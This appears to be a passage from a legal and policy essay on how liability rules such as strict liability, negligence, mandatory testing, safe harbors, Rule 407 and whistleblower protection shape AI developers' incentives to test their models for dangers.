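There is little direct evidence that AI developers avoid tests because they fear lawsuits. The closest evidence is a group of allegations in suits against OpenAI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) summarizes the Raine family's claim that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so it could launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. Plaintiffs in several other suits make similar claims. Even if true, these claims suggest that OpenAI was in a hurry, not that it feared what the tests would find.

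OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit relies on its claim that it evaluated GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model passed. A developer that expects to make this argument in court has a reason to test, at least in ways it expects the model to pass.

Developers have also looked for bad news and published it. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for misconduct by its own models, and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. But companies choose which tests to disclose, and a test that a manager quietly cancels may leave no public trace. Many providers' contracts also restrict benchmarking by outsiders, which limits what others can discover, although a company may only want to stop competitors from copying its product.

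In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that companies gain more than they lose by documenting their safety work. They cite research in the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough records of risk management can reduce a company's liability. But they also warn that before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal safety procedures while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A company can therefore document its safety work extensively and still avoid the most important question.

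Test records mainly hurt companies that find a danger and carry on anyway, so the temptation to avoid testing should be strongest at companies that don't expect to act on a bad result.

### Ramakrishnan and Weil on strict liability

If a developer had to pay for the harm its model caused no matter how careful it had been, a court would have less need to ask what the developer knew. Weil (2025) defends this approach in *The Case for AI Liability* as a way to make developers take account of harm to outsiders, who can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor. A developer that bore the full cost would have a reason to invest in testing and other precautions, including ones no regulator had thought of.

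Weil considers negligence too narrow. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects a court to ask similarly limited questions about an AI developer, such as whether it used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

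Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. To accept the comparison, a court would have to find that a highly significant risk remains even when developers take reasonable care, and Weil expects disagreement about that. Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a human did it. It would apply only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen the conduct, so it wouldn't cover the criminal's attack on the hospital.

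Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, replies that any form of liability discourages testing and that strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best. Evidence of fault would still matter, because it can lead to punitive damages and bigger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability could also make the problem worse, because evidence that the product caused the harm would be more damaging to the company. Under negligence, such evidence hurts a company only if the company was also careless, but under strict liability it may be all the victim needs to win.

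To see when this matters, suppose a version of the earlier example in which outsiders suffer the $0 or $40 of harm, the developer is strictly liable to them, and the test is free.

| What victims can prove | Profit without testing | Average profit with testing | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can always prove that the model caused the harm | $9.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| They can prove it a quarter of the time without the developer's test results, and always with them | $14.06 | $10.00 | −$4.06 |
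| They can prove it just as often as in the row above, but the developer can remove a danger it finds for $5 per unit | $14.06 | $15.03 | $0.97 |

In the middle row, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay only $5 per unit in compensation, a quarter of the average harm. One that tests and finds a danger must pay the full $40. A developer would therefore give up about $4 per potential buyer to avoid a free test. Testing is worthwhile only if victims can prove their cases at least about 84% of the time without the developer's help. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that test results always reach the court favors Ramakrishnan's side.

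The bottom row is closer to the situation of a hosted model's developer, who can respond to a bad result by adding a filter. A developer of open weights can't do that for copies people already have, so the middle row is more likely to apply. Strict liability would therefore discourage testing most for the models that are hardest to correct.

Strict liability might also encourage open release. Ramakrishnan points out that a victim of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the attacker ran open weights than if they used a hosted service that kept logs. Unlike strict liability, negligence gives the developer a reason to choose the safer option, because a court could treat an unjustified open release as careless.

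Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it owns. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose a basic safety program that costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that damage, an advanced one ($50 million, 0.5%), or a comprehensive one ($200 million, 0.1%). Moving from basic to advanced costs $40 million more and saves society $1 billion in expected damage. But under strict liability it saves the developer only $25 million, because the developer can lose no more than $5 billion.

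Negligence can do better here, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable, choosing it removes $50 million in expected liability for an extra $40 million. The comprehensive program costs an extra $190 million to avoid the same $50 million, so on these figures negligence doesn't give the developer enough incentive to choose it, although Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is significant. If the potential damage is that large, neither form of liability will reliably produce the right amount of testing.

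Weil's best argument against negligence is that a victim who says a developer should have run another test must also prove that the test would have prevented the injury. The victim might argue, for example, that the developer would have found the danger and added a safeguard. Ramakrishnan responds that courts often relax this kind of requirement. When a company fails to give a warning, for instance, they may presume that the victim would have followed it. That presumption is reasonable for a missing warning, but a jury would have to guess much more to decide what a missing test would have found.

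Neither side has data on how AI developers respond to liability. Strict liability would probably encourage testing of hosted models, where logs make harm easier to trace and corrections are easy to make. For open-weight models, Ramakrishnan's objections are more convincing. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks in advance and should give independent parties the power to check that they do.

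### Compulsory tests and outside auditors

A legal duty to test removes most of a developer's choice about whether to test, but it is hard to decide which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that federal rules make manufacturers test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattresses for 30 minutes of fire resistance but no longer. AI developers could likewise treat a required test as the most they had to do. A fixed list of tests would also become outdated quickly, and it couldn't cover capabilities that nobody expects.

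A better rule would set the effort and schedule for testing instead of a fixed list. For example, a developer might have to retest released models every few months with the best public harness and as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford. This rule is vaguer, so it would be harder for a regulator to enforce. But it would still catch a developer that never tests, whereas a deadline for investigating reports has no effect until somebody submits a report.

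Requiring a regulator to show that an AI model is dangerous before it can order a test would repeat a mistake in the law on chemicals, because the lack of tests would protect the developer. According to Wagner, the Environmental Protection Agency could order companies to test chemicals already on sale but seldom did, partly because it first had to make elaborate findings. In 1987 a federal appeals court sent one test order back because there was little evidence that people were exposed to the chemical.

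Outside auditors can choose the tests instead of the people who benefit from a good result. The main problem is that these auditors may not be independent. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent testing groups, and that some probably still have a financial interest in their old employers. These groups also depend on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, so an unwelcome report could lose them their next project. A legal right of access would help, as would having a regulator choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer.

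Legislatures could instead penalize developers that don't hire auditors. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer loses a lawsuit over a risk that it never had independent experts investigate, and personal liability for its directors and officers after certain catastrophes. But victims must win in court first, so the penalties never apply if nobody can prove which model caused the harm.

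### Presuming knowledge

A court or regulator could treat a developer as knowing whatever a proper test would have revealed, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission does with firms that receive a warning and fail to investigate. The developer could not then use ignorance as a defense against a claim that it should have reported the danger or acted on it. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues for liability rules that would make companies rigorously investigate what they choose not to know. The proposal builds on Lahav's idea of using lawsuits to obtain the missing studies.

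One objection to the presumption is that somebody must decide what a skipped test would have shown. After an attack, everyone knows which tool setup made the model dangerous, and a jury may think the danger should have been obvious beforehand. A careful developer can also run reasonable tests and find nothing. For the presumption to be fair, it should apply only when a developer skipped a test that its own framework, the law or common practice called for.

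Presumed knowledge also doesn't prove that the model caused the harm. In the middle row of the table, strict liability makes the developer's knowledge irrelevant, but the developer still gains from ignorance because victims usually can't prove causation. Presuming causation as well would make testing worth $1 again. But it could also make a developer pay for an attack that used someone else's model, so a court should require some evidence connecting the model to the attack.

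### Safe harbors for developers and researchers

A safe harbor could protect a developer from having its own test results used against it. If victims in the example could never use those results, they could still prove only a quarter of their cases. A free test would then be worth about 6 cents per potential buyer to the developer, compared with minus $4.06 without the protection. The protection removes the reason to avoid testing but gives the developer almost no reason to pay for it, so it would work better alongside a duty to test than in place of one.

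This protection would deprive victims of some of the best evidence of what the company knew. A time limit would reduce that loss. The developer could have a few weeks after a bad result to confirm it and apply temporary restrictions, and the result couldn't support a claim for punitive damages until that period ended. Without a limit, the safe harbor would cover a developer that confirmed a danger and continued as before, which is the conduct that most deserves punishment.

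A broader safe harbor could protect developers from most lawsuits over customers' misuse if a licensed private body audited and certified them each year. Developers would have a strong reason to run the tests that certification required, but less reason to run others. If several bodies competed to certify developers, some might attract business by being lenient. The government could revoke a lenient body's license, but it might not notice the leniency until after an attack.

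Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. A tester who breaks a developer's terms of service risks losing access or facing a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and a legislature could require that promise. This would also give developers more reason to test, because if outsiders are likely to find the danger anyway, the developer is better off finding it first. Published research would also make it easier for victims to prove their cases without the developer's files.

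Criminals would also claim to be researchers, and the two can look similar in a developer's logs. The protection could be limited to people who register beforehand, attack only systems they have permission to test, and report dangerous results privately. Registration would exclude some anonymous testers who are good at finding problems. The protection would also do little for tests of open weights, which researchers can already run without the developer's cooperation.

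### Rule 407 and later repairs

Federal Rule of Evidence 407, mentioned in connection with Grok, generally stops a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove earlier fault. Spier cites the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar, who explains that withdrawing a product can look like an admission of guilt and encourage victims to sue, so a company may keep selling something dangerous to avoid drawing attention to it. The company also has too little reason to learn about the risks. In Ben-Shahar's analysis, keeping a recall out of evidence restores the company's incentives to investigate and to act.

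The rule probably does less to encourage AI testing than this suggests. Federal courts have generally applied it to repairs but not to the investigations that led to them. In the hypothetical case, a victim attacked before day 10 might be unable to use the developer's new filter to prove negligence, but could still use the engineers' report on why the filter was necessary. Potential claimants also learn from a public withdrawal that something was wrong, even if the jury never hears about the withdrawal.

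Congress could extend the rule to cover investigations. An extension that covered every safety test, however, would have kept Ford's crash tests from the jury in a case like the Pinto's. An extension limited to tests that a developer runs after an injury would be easier to justify, because it couldn't hide what the developer knew when the injury happened. But it wouldn't encourage testing before anyone is hurt.

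### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who knows that a manager has cancelled a test is often the only person who can report it. If the law protects that employee from being fired for telling a regulator, the company will find it harder to stay ignorant on purpose. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. Many dangerous capabilities don't pose a risk that severe, so a broader law could also protect employees who report that their company has broken its own testing commitments.

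Managers could respond to whistleblower laws by telling fewer people about the results or by never planning the test, which would leave employees with no finding to report. A disclosure could also give attackers the method, so the laws should favor confidential reports to an agency with the expertise to assess them. These laws are most useful once somebody inside the company has become suspicious. In the hypothetical case, managers would take a much greater risk by telling the engineers to stop testing on day 30 if an engineer could safely report that order.
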